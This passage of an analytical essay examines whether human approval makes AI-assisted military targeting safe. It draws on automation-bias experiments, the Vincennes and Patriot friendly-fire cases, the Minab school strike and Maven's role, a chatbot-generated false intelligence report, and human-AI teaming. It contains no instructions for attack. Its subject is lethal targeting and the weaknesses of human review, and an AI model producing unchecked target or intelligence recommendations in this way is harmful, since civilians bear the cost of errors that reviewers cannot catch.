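There is little evidence about serving officers' attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which some military groups trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how to use and supervise it, which resembles the cadets' answers. But the overall trust score did not predict who followed wrong advice, so surveys of officers may not be a good guide to how much they rely on AI.

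### Random advice in a drone simulation

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. Its two studies involved 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. To make the stakes feel real, the researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They also warned that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

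In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. A tick on a photograph meant enemies and a wavy line meant civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot analysed nothing, although it had told participants that it could process such images but could make mistakes. It disagreed with them in half of the rounds, regardless of who was right.

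When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first study and 67% in the second. Their first answers were right 72% and 65% of the time, but accuracy fell to 54% and 41% after the robot disagreed. Participants almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed, so accuracy over the whole task fell by only about half as much.

The robot's appearance had little effect. Students deferred about as often to a life-sized machine in the room as to a projection of it. In the online study, people deferred to a talkative humanoid in 68% of disagreements and to a plain device that showed its opinion in a text box in 65%. The robot's perceived intelligence mattered more. People were also less willing to change their answer from "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse, so they were easier to talk out of an attack than into one.

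The participants' choices were more reasonable than they look, though it is fair in hindsight to call them overtrust. Their confidence in their first answers averaged about 55 on a scale of 0 to 100, and those who reversed their answers were less confident than those who didn't. In the online study, they rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Someone who thinks they have a 55% chance of being right, and that the robot has a 70% chance, should follow the robot. Their mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was good at the task. They had no way to check, because the researchers never told them which answers were right.

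Participants could take as long as they liked, so haste can't explain the result. More likely, they had nothing to check the robot's advice against, because the symbol had gone by the time the robot spoke and they had only a memory of a brief image. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare the picture with a guide. An officer watching live video is closer to the aircraft rounds, while one remembering a vehicle that has just driven behind a building is closer to the symbol task.

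### How far volunteers stand in for operators

Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public could reasonably stand in for military personnel in their experiment, because fairly junior staff identify aircraft and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently. The West Point results count against this, since cadets given the same brief instructions were much better at the task than the public and responded differently to advice. Holbrook and colleagues make no such argument for their drone task, which they say bears no resemblance to how armed forces detect threats.

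The public's error rates are a poor guide to how often a trained crew would follow bad advice, because a crew knows the equipment, has seen it fail and can often consult another source. But experience with a good system can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people followed more wrong advice from aids that were consistently accurate than from aids whose accuracy varied. An operator whose system has been right for months may check it less than a volunteer who has just started using it.

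All three experiments also left out much of an operator's job. None measured whether people miss a threat because the aid gives no alert. Each participant worked alone, whereas an officer usually hears about a target from several people, any of whom may have misread a screen.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser hit the airliner and killed the roughly 290 people on board.

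The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and read their transponder codes. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that data tapes recovered from the system showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending the code that the airport had assigned to it. However, the crew had told the captain that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

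The first error was in identifying the aircraft. An operator selected it as it took off and checked its transponder on a separate device. That device did not automatically follow a selected aircraft, so it kept receiving signals from near the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had left. It picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, probably from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew kept using that label even though the code never appeared again.

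In the last minute, a sailor began wrongly calling out that the aircraft was descending, although the screen at that station would have shown it climbing. The officer responsible for air defence repeated this to the captain without looking at the console in front of them, and later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them." Another officer had suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain had raised a hand in acknowledgement.

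The captain decided to fire three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. For most of that time, the gunboats seemed more dangerous. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already expect. This resembles the anchoring in the timed experiments, except that the anchor was a colleague's announcement.

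The official record does not support Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this, which they present as algorithm aversion. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US military officer, wrote in his review of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. It supplied height, speed and codes, and people had to work out what they meant. In the terms used here, it provided information synthesis and made no recommendation that the crew could reject. The crew relied too little on its data, mainly by failing to read it, and too much on one another.

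It is also uncertain whether reading the data correctly would have saved the airliner. The investigating officer thought the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted this, because an aircraft at that height and distance could still have attacked, and a military aircraft can send a civilian code. All three were judging their own service or command, and the investigation cleared everyone involved of culpable conduct.

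The crew of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft climbing, and the ship's captain judged that it was no threat. The captain's decision was easier, though, because the aircraft was not heading for *Sides*.

Some of the confusion may have come from the system. A later study, *The Vicennes incident*, examined whether people had mixed up the track numbers that the computers gave to Flight 655 and another aircraft. The tapes show that the flight's number changed soon after take-off, and that an operator who later called up the old number got an aircraft 110 miles away. If others did the same, they may have read out accurate figures for the wrong aircraft. The official investigation found no sign that the computers had confused the two tracks, but the people using them could still have done so.

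### The Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries had only minutes to shoot down incoming ballistic missiles. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the batteries appear to have destroyed nine missiles. They also misidentified and shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response.

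The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, investigated the Patriot's performance. Its full report is classified, but SpaceNews reports the main points of a public summary. The panel found that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a bigger role in choosing targets. The equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones performed poorly, and the military could not combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

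The panel's findings implicate the system's designers, and the people who decided how units would use it, at least as much as the operators. Observers often cite these deaths as examples of automation bias, and Horowitz and Kahn mention an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. But an operator who doubted the Patriot's label had no combined picture from other sensors to check it against. If crews are told to let the machine decide, they are following orders when they do so, and changing their attitude to AI would not remove the cause.

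A rule that crews must trust the system's data over their colleagues' reports might have helped on the *Vincennes*, where the data was accurate, but it would have been useless or harmful with the Patriots, whose system had the wrong identification. Crews can judge correctly whether to trust the data or their colleagues only if they know which parts of the system are reliable. On the *Vincennes*, the radar's altitude reading was sound, but the separate transponder check could pick up the wrong aircraft.

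### What training can and cannot correct

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reports that the *Vincennes* crew had spent a full year training with Aegis, including in simulated combat. In an exercise in the Philippines less than two months before the shooting, the crew had to pick out attacking aircraft from ordinary air traffic. However, the Navy had sent the *Vincennes* to the Gulf early, so it missed two exercises designed for the region. The ship had also never been in combat.

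Training can make a particular check habitual. The air defence officer could have seen that the aircraft was climbing by glancing at the console, and a crew could practise that check until everyone made it before passing on a report of a descent. The US Department of Defense investigation recommended exercises in which some practice targets fly like airliners close to simulated enemies. Such exercises are most useful if they also include the noise, the jammed gun and the second fight, since the crew had already shown that it could sort aircraft in calmer conditions.

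Teaching people to be generally more sceptical is riskier. Suppose an operator and an aid disagree 100 times, and the aid is right in 70 of those cases. An operator who can't tell good advice from bad and defers to the aid 60% of the time ends up with the right answer in 54 cases. After a course on automation bias, the same operator defers only 30% of the time. They now follow wrong advice nine times instead of 18, but they have the right answer in only 42 cases. The course helps only if it teaches the operator to recognise when the aid is wrong, or if the aid is usually wrong when the two disagree.

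For the same reason, instructors need to choose carefully how often a training aid fails. If it never fails, operators get no practice at catching mistakes. But they may learn to dismiss a system that is nearly always right in service if the training aid is wrong half the time, as in all three experiments. One solution is to include many failures but tell trainees that failures are less common in real use, and to concentrate on the conditions that cause them, such as two aircraft close together.

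Operator training cannot prevent some errors. It could have taught the operator on the *Vincennes* to move the transponder device by hand, but it could not have made the device follow the right aircraft. It also cannot show operators that a map is out of date, as the maps covering the school in Minab reportedly were. The *Vincennes* investigators therefore also asked the Navy to look at two design changes that would help even a tired and frightened crew: making the device follow a selected aircraft automatically, and showing altitude on the large screens that the captain used.

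People already knew about the Patriot's underlying fault. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board as saying that the problem was "not exactly a surprise", and that the Board was puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. Operators could have learned to expect the system to misidentify some aircraft, but they would still have needed a way to tell which ones, and enough time to do so before an incoming missile arrived.

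## Whether human approval makes fast targeting safe

Governments usually respond to worries about AI in targeting by promising that a person will approve each strike. Admiral Brad Cooper leads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which is responsible for American operations against Iran. The moderator of a Council on Foreign Relations panel noted that Cooper has confirmed that the command uses AI in various ways but says that humans make the final decisions to strike.

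Approval makes targeting safer only if it stops some of the wrongful strikes. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

1. A person sees each recommendation before anyone acts on it.
2. That person can learn something about the target that the software does not know.
3. They have enough time to learn it.
4. They are free to refuse.

Approval fails if any one of these is missing, so the probabilities multiply:

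share of wrongful strikes stopped = share a person sees × share of those with an error they could find × share of those with time to find it × share of those they refuse

Suppose a reviewer sees 95% of wrongful strike recommendations, could find the error in 30% of those, has time to find it in 60% of that group, and refuses 80% of the strikes whose errors they find. The reviewer would then stop about 14% of wrongful strikes. Unlimited time would raise that to 23%, and doubling the share of errors the reviewer could find would raise it to 27%. These invented figures illustrate why extra time does little for a reviewer who has no new information.

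The best-known case in favour of human judgement met all four conditions. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right; the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust. His reasons came from outside the system. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he knew the satellites were new and unproven. He also had a few minutes to think and could report what he believed.

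Petrov was deciding what to tell his superiors, not whether to fire, and he later said he had put the odds at about even. The story is famous because he was right. An officer who dismissed a real attack for the same reasons would have deprived the Soviet leadership of much of its warning time. Still, Petrov had evidence beyond what the satellites provided, and in more recent cases reviewers have often had no such evidence.

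### How Maven speeds up targeting

The Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that puts many kinds of sensor data on one screen, came out of Project Maven. The Pentagon started that project in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and Google, an early partner, withdrew the following year, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

Klare summarises a talk in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how US forces used Maven against Iran. The software merged the sensor data, identified the friendly unit best placed to attack a given target, and then proposed ways to carry out the attack, including the direction of approach and the munitions. Staff used to do this work in separate programs. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven reduces hours or days of planning to minutes.

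Much of that time is saved after somebody has decided that a place is a target. Choosing a weapon and assigning an aircraft can go faster even if nobody rechecks what is there.

Accounts differ on how much the software also chooses targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, Anthropic's language model, ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. An analyst given a point of interest still has to build the case for attacking it, while an analyst given a target is more likely to look only for reasons to reject it.

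### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school building had once been inside the base. A wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the school had its own entrances by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

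The US target record still described a military site. In 2019, an American analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not connected to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The Los Angeles Times uncovered these events, and The Decoder summarises them. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

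The strike came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. At least two missiles hit the school and a pharmacy next to it, according to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties. A fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022 concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled out a stray missile and spillover from an attack on the base. The missiles therefore worked as planned, and the error was in the choice of target.

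There is no final count of the dead. Airwars, which identified victims by name, recorded at least 157. According to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), the UN mission also counted 157, including 123 children. The local prosecutor gave 156. Iranian state media gave a higher number, which news agencies report differently. AP reports 168 dead in total, while CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports 168 children and 14 adults. All the sources agree that most of the victims were children.

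What the public knows about the strike comes from sources of very different standing:

| Standing | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Official US statements | The attack "correlated" with US strikes on the base; the Pentagon is investigating |
| Press reports citing unnamed US officials | Early assessments pointed to US responsibility; the intelligence was out of date |
| UN mission | The US aimed at the school building and was reckless in failing to verify what it was |
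| Unpublished | The Pentagon's findings; what part Maven played; whether anyone rechecked the intelligence |

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US attack on the school was a war crime, a conclusion that is not legally binding and that the US government rejects. *UN Report*, an article by Anzalone (2026) for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission as calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". On that view, the US meant to hit the building and did too little to find out what was in it, but the mission did not say that American officers knew it was a school.

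CENTCOM received the Pentagon's own findings in April. CNN's sources said CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had told investigators, even though commanders who were still launching strikes could have learned from it. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, but another source said the two could have gone ahead together.

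### What a reviewer could have found

A person probably approved the Minab strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). That is an informed guess, but it fits both US doctrine and what Cooper has said. Even if Petraeus is right, that doesn't establish what the person saw. In the targeting cycle described earlier, a commander approves a ranked list and can therefore approve a target without looking closely at its entry.

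Even a careful check might not have helped, because the file contained the same mistake as the recommendation. Someone who opened the file would have read that the building belonged to a naval base. Semafor's reporters similarly wrote that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones, and it was unclear whether anyone had requested such a comparison.

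Old photographs may not be the full explanation either. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If that is right, the images were taken in about 2019, when the wall, the separate entrances and the play area were already there. Someone who expected to see a base could have mistaken a walled yard with its own gate for part of one. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread accurate data in much the same way.

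The evidence that would have exposed the mistake was outside the target file, in the school's website, the public satellite images and the analyst's note. The US military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before operations against Iran, but whether it vetted this one is not public.

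Adding reviewers helps only if they have different evidence. Suppose three people check a target and each would catch half of all errors. If they catch errors independently, only one error in eight gets past all three. If all three read the same file and miss the same errors, half still get through, even though the order carries the same three signatures.

In a related case, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. In the spring of 2026, it circulated a report that the ship, which was in the Middle East, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* gives more of their account. Armed personnel were planning to board the ship and aircraft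 were already in the air when the military learned that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, but boarding the ship by force could have led to a confrontation.

In this case, a human check worked, though late. The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at a special operations command with finding that AI had generated the report, but leaves unclear whether this was the same analyst who had used the chatbot. Either way, the discovery depended on knowing how the report was made. An officer further up the chain who saw only the finished report could have read it closely and found no reason to object, and might not have known that there was an AI recommendation to review.

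Accounts of Israel's Lavender system raise the same problem, but they are disputed. In April 2024, the magazine +972 published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the software rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said that it had marked up to 37,000 people, and that the army accepted the results after a sample suggested that about 10% were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

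If the officers were right, the check could catch only the mistake of marking a woman. A 10% error rate would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and confirming their sex would remove only the women. Spending twenty minutes on the same check would not have protected any more of them. If the military's description is right, analysts had other evidence to compare with the software's, and the important unknown is how often they used it.

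### What 1,000 targets a day means for each review

Headquarters staff can review many targets at once, which critics often overlook when they cite the pace of the war with Iran as evidence that nobody could have reviewed the targets properly. A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but with 20 reviewers working around the clock, each target could get about 29 minutes of one reviewer's time. If three reviewers had to examine every target, each could spend just under 10 minutes on it.

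None of these figures shows how long anyone spent on a particular target. The number of reviewers is not public, and The Decoder's figure of roughly 1,000 is for targets that the software suggested, which may differ from the number struck. Staff can also study a fixed building for weeks before a war and approve the strike quickly on the day. An average of 29 minutes could include some targets that had a month of work and others that had none.

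The pace on 28 February is an especially poor explanation for Minab. Nearly seven years passed between the analyst's note and the strike, which was plenty of time for someone to spend half an hour on the building. There was too little time, however, to go through all the records before the war began. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike*, which relates an earlier CNN report, analysts could not update all of the information before the strikes. The United States and Israel largely imposed this deadline on themselves, since they chose when to attack.

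Updating records on the Iranian navy may also have been a low priority. The New York Times reported that President Trump had made the navy a top priority in the war, but that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the target database, had historically concentrated on other subjects, such as Iran's missiles. When political priorities change faster than analysts can update their files, planners can suddenly need targets from the files that have had the least attention.

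A faster pace can also increase the number of wrongful strikes, even if each review is as accurate as before. Suppose that one target in 200 is a civilian building, and that reviewers catch 60% of those errors. A force that reviews 100 targets a day would wrongly strike about one civilian building every five days. At 1,000 targets a day, it would strike about two every day. Lawfare likewise warns that AI lets bad data cause harm at greater speed and scale.

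The comparison is fair only if the faster force strikes more targets overall. If it would have attacked the same 3,000 sites anyway, speed only makes the mistakes happen sooner. Even then, it removes a chance to learn from them. A force that attacks 100 sites a day and discovers a wrongful strike after a week can still recheck the remaining 2,300, whereas one that attacks 1,000 a day would have finished four days before the discovery.

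### Who is free to refuse

An officer who refuses a target usually has to give a reason, while one who approves it can rely on the file. This makes it harder to refuse when the doubt is vague, as it often will be if the officer has no separate evidence. Whether anyone doubted the Minab target on the day is not public.

A reviewer can reject one building, but only senior commanders can postpone an operation or hold back every target with an old record, and either step may have been more useful. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 planned targets have records that nobody has refreshed for years, and five of those targets are now civilian buildings. Holding back all 150 would avoid five wrongful strikes and delay 145 lawful ones. A few days' delay might matter very little for an empty depot, but people could die if the delay spares a building from which the enemy is directing missile fire, so commanders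 might make exceptions for targets like that.

Whether anyone makes such an argument depends partly on whether it is someone's job. Congress created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dramatically scaled it back before the war, according to Michigan Public (2026). In January 2026, Hegseth also announced a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Some barriers only waste time, but a rule that looks like bureaucracy, such as requiring someone to confirm the age of a target record, can prevent an attack on a school.

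### Competing explanations for the strike

Semafor's sources blamed people and old data, not AI. There are good reasons to believe them. An outdated record was enough to put the school on a target list, whatever software the planners used. American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, so the problem predates the language models. But "human error" covers very different failures, such as a reviewer ignoring a clear warning or reading a file that contained none.

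Others focus more on the institution. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 there was hardly anyone to fill the jobs. Lawfare argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but lacks the institutional commitment to do so.

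A third group of critics, cited by Klare, thinks over-reliance on AI contributed to targeting errors in Iran. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target, and the New York Times reported that investigators had looked into whether AI was to blame. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Pentagon officials maintain that Maven does not independently select targets. Both statements could be true if the software proposed the site and a person selected it.

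A recommendation from Maven would not by itself prove over-reliance. Maven could have brought up a site that planners would otherwise have left alone, or made an old record look current by putting it on a new list. It could also have made no difference, because the target was already in the plans. To tell which happened, investigators would need to know when the site first appeared on a target list, who opened its file, and whether that person would normally have asked for new images. Petraeus's belief that a human made the final decision doesn't help, because a human could have made it in any of these cases.

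The institutional explanation has the most support in the public evidence. It accounts for the disconnected tool, the old database and the repeated reviews that changed nothing, and it can include individual mistakes. The claim that AI made things worse is plausible but depends on evidence the Pentagon has not released.

### Changes since the strike

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian or military. CENTCOM has also added more public information to the process and strengthened procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

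These changes give reviewers evidence from outside the target file, which they seem to have lacked in Minab. A school's website can contradict a database because different people wrote them for different purposes.

Most of the warnings will probably be false, but they could still be worth having. Suppose that five of 1,000 planned targets are civilian buildings, and that the software flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It would flag about 104 targets, of which only four are civilian. If each flag takes half an hour to check, checking them all takes 52 hours, or less than three hours for 20 reviewers. That is little work to spare four civilian buildings, provided that the reviewers still take the flags seriously after dozens of false ones.

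Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. If it flags a school and an analyst removes that school from the day's list, the old record remains until somebody changes it, and another planner may use it. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could lead to more deadly errors. There is also little reason to assume that the technology reduces harm without good data. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia.

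### The case for speed

Armed forces have strong reasons to want faster decisions. A truck carrying a ballistic missile may stop, fire and drive away within minutes. If it leaves after 10 minutes and approval takes 15, it will escape every time and can fire again at a city or a barracks. A fair comparison of fast and slow approval has to count the people killed by that missile as well as the victims of wrongful strikes, even though nobody traces their deaths to a slow approval.

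Speed is especially valuable at the start of a war. An enemy that survives the first hours can scatter its launchers, move its commanders and begin to shoot back, so attacking 1,000 sites in one day may prevent losses that attacking 100 a day for ten days would not. US officials also argue that the country must not fall behind in AI because it may one day have to fight China or another adversary that uses it well. In such a war, a force that needed an hour for each decision would be reacting to positions the enemy had already left.

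Slow manual targeting is not safe in itself, as the old records in Syria suggest, and faster planning can even make strikes more careful. Suppose software cuts the planning for one target from five hours to 10 minutes. The same staff could plan 30 times as many strikes, or plan the same number and spend nearly five hours on each looking for signs of civilians. The effect on safety depends on how much of the saved time commanders spend on checking, and a commander judged by the number of targets destroyed has little reason to spend it that way.

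The argument for checking targets quickly is much stronger for a missile truck than for the building in Minab. Surprise may have required the US to strike many fixed sites at once, but that did not justify checking the building quickly, because staff could have checked those sites long before the war without alerting anyone.

Defence against incoming missiles is the hardest case for anyone who wants a person to approve every shot. Suppose a missile flying just above the sea comes over a warship's horizon 25 kilometres away. The ship needs 10 seconds to track and classify it, and must fire at least 12 seconds before impact.

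| Missile speed | Time until impact | Time left for approval |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres a second | 83 seconds | 61 seconds |
| 900 metres a second | 28 seconds | 6 seconds |

These are round figures for illustration. Against the slower missile, an officer could look at the track and perhaps ask a colleague about it. Against the faster one, the officer has six seconds, or one second per missile if six arrive together. Nobody can learn anything new about a target in one second, so the officer would either approve by reflex, which adds no protection, or hesitate and lose the ship.

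People can still make the important decision before an attack. The crew can choose when to switch on the automatic mode, which directions it covers, and how fast and how low an object must fly before the system fires. Firing automatically at missiles is more defensible than striking buildings automatically because the system can recognise an incoming missile from what it is doing at that moment, and few civilian objects fly towards a warship at 900 metres a second. A school and a barracks can look the same from above, and telling them apart may depend on a record that was last updated ten years ago.

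Automatic defence can still kill the wrong people, as Patriot batteries did in 2003 when they shot down two friendly aircraft. A crew that expects friendly or civilian aircraft nearby would need to set narrower limits, or keep the automatic mode off and accept a greater risk from missiles. The crew has to choose while there is still time to find out what other aircraft are in the area.

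## When people and a decision aid work as a team

A warship's crew and its automatic gun share a task, but few sailors would call the gun a colleague. It fires within limits the crew sets and can't respond to a change of plan unless somebody changes a setting. Some designers want newer decision aids to behave more like colleagues, but researchers disagree about whether that is a sensible aim. They agree that a person and an aid together should make better decisions than either would alone, but in most experiments the pair has not done so.

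### What makes a team

Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, later examined how machines could fit into teams. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, start from how people coordinate with each other. They give four requirements:

- **Shared goals.** The members agree, often without saying so, to put the group's aims ahead of their own short-term ones, and to warn the others if they drop out.
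- **Common ground.** They share the knowledge and assumptions they need to understand each other, and they correct misunderstandings when they notice them.
- **Predictability.** Each can roughly anticipate what the others will do.
- **Directability.** Each can get the others to change course when conditions change.

Drivers on a busy road meet these requirements to a modest degree. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may break the usual rules, but turns on the hazard lights so that other drivers stop expecting normal behaviour.

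Common ground takes continual effort, even when everyone has the same information. At an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one staff member had noticed it and called that person to check.

A good trauma team easily meets all four requirements. If a nurse can't get a line into a vein, a colleague may prepare a needle to put into the bone instead before anyone asks, because both know that the child may need blood. A display that gathers findings and then recommends a transfusion meets few of these requirements. Its purpose matches the team's, and clinicians can learn when to expect its advice. But it may have no record of what the leader has already ordered. If the blood pressure cuff was loose, the leader can tell a nurse to ignore the reading, but may have no quick way to make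 the software recalculate without it.

In a command post, software that proposes strikes may be easier to redirect, since staff can change the priorities and get new options. Its weakness is in maintaining common ground with them. A colleague who had seen both the analyst's note about the school in Minab and the outdated target record would have been expected to point out the conflict, but software that draws only on the record can't.

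In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) reduce the requirements for designers to two. Users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily. The first requirement matters in aviation, for example, because automation can compensate for ice on a wing without making this obvious to the crew, who then have to take over suddenly when the automation reaches its limit. A simple alarm may not solve the problem, because a fixed threshold tends to trigger it too early or too late.

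### The dispute over the word "teammate"

The National Academies committee argues that researchers and designers should think of AI as a teammate. A soldier depends on a gun, a helmet and a map, but these are not members of the team because they have no roles that depend on what others do. An AI system can have such a role, and the committee thinks coordination matters more as the technology becomes more capable. It sees no need for a teammate to be human, since armed forces have long worked with dogs and other animals. It also does not think that calling a machine a teammate makes it anyone's equal or puts it beyond human control. It accepts that current systems fall well short of being good teammates.

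The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Hitting the Books*, an extract from the book *Human-Centered AI*, that calling a machine a "teammate" gives users false expectations of what it can do and take responsibility for. It can also lead to worse designs. One team building a rescue robot had it describe its camera images to the operators in text messages, although the video would have given them more information faster. Shneiderman prefers the terms "supertools" and "tele-bots" for devices that extend what people can do while a person stays in control, such as a surgical robot whose instruments the surgeon guides from a console.

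Both of Shneiderman's worries apply to the running examples. A nurse who thinks of the display as a colleague might assume it would point out that nobody has examined the child's abdomen. In a command post, each officer might feel that the software had vouched for a target, so the decision was less their own. Changing the word may not prevent this, though. The Belgian cadets and officers in the drone simulation felt slightly less responsible when an AI merely gave them a recommendation.

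But a machine can work well as a tool and still disrupt a team. The National Academies committee describes an experiment in which software filled one of three positions in a drone crew. The software communicated successfully in a restricted form of English but did not provide information the others needed until they asked, which delayed their work on targets. Over time, the people began to behave like the software, and coordination broke down across the crew. Testing only the software's messages would have missed this problem. The same research found that a software teammate could set a good example and improve a crew's coordination, and similar coaching helped human teams in practice resuscitations.

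Cohen and colleagues think the dispute partly confuses "teamness" with whether people see the software as a teammate or as human-like. Teamness is the degree to which a decision emerges from the interaction between person and machine and can't be divided into what each contributed. A pair can have a lot of teamness even if the person regards the software as an object. Evidence is mixed on whether people make better decisions when they see the software as a teammate.

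This suggests that designers can use research on teams without encouraging users to treat software as a person. The committee would probably agree, since it calls human-like features misleading. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, call the argument "quite sterile" and propose the word "sidekick", which Shneiderman also thinks overstates what the systems can do. Most current aids are still tools. Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, reviewed 24 recent works and concluded that the systems remain largely passive, partly because designers have concentrated on explaining the AI's output.

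### When a pair beats the better of the two

Complementarity means that a person and an aid together make better decisions than either would alone. This is a stricter test than whether the aid helps the person. If a clinician scores 80% alone and 83% with an aid that scores 85% by itself, the aid has helped the clinician, but the pair has not achieved complementarity.

Suppose that a clinician is right in 80% of yes-or-no decisions and an aid in 85%, and that their errors are independent, so the clinician is no more likely to be wrong when the aid is. Multiplying the rates gives four possible outcomes:

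| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 68% | 12% |
| Clinician wrong | 17% | 3% |

The clinician and the aid are both right in 68% of cases and disagree in 29%. If the clinician settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair is right in 68% + 14.5% = 82.5% of cases, which is worse than the aid alone. To match the aid's 85%, the clinician has to settle 17 of every 29 disagreements correctly, or about 59%. Settling all of them correctly would give 97%, the most the pair can achieve if they never reconsider a shared answer.

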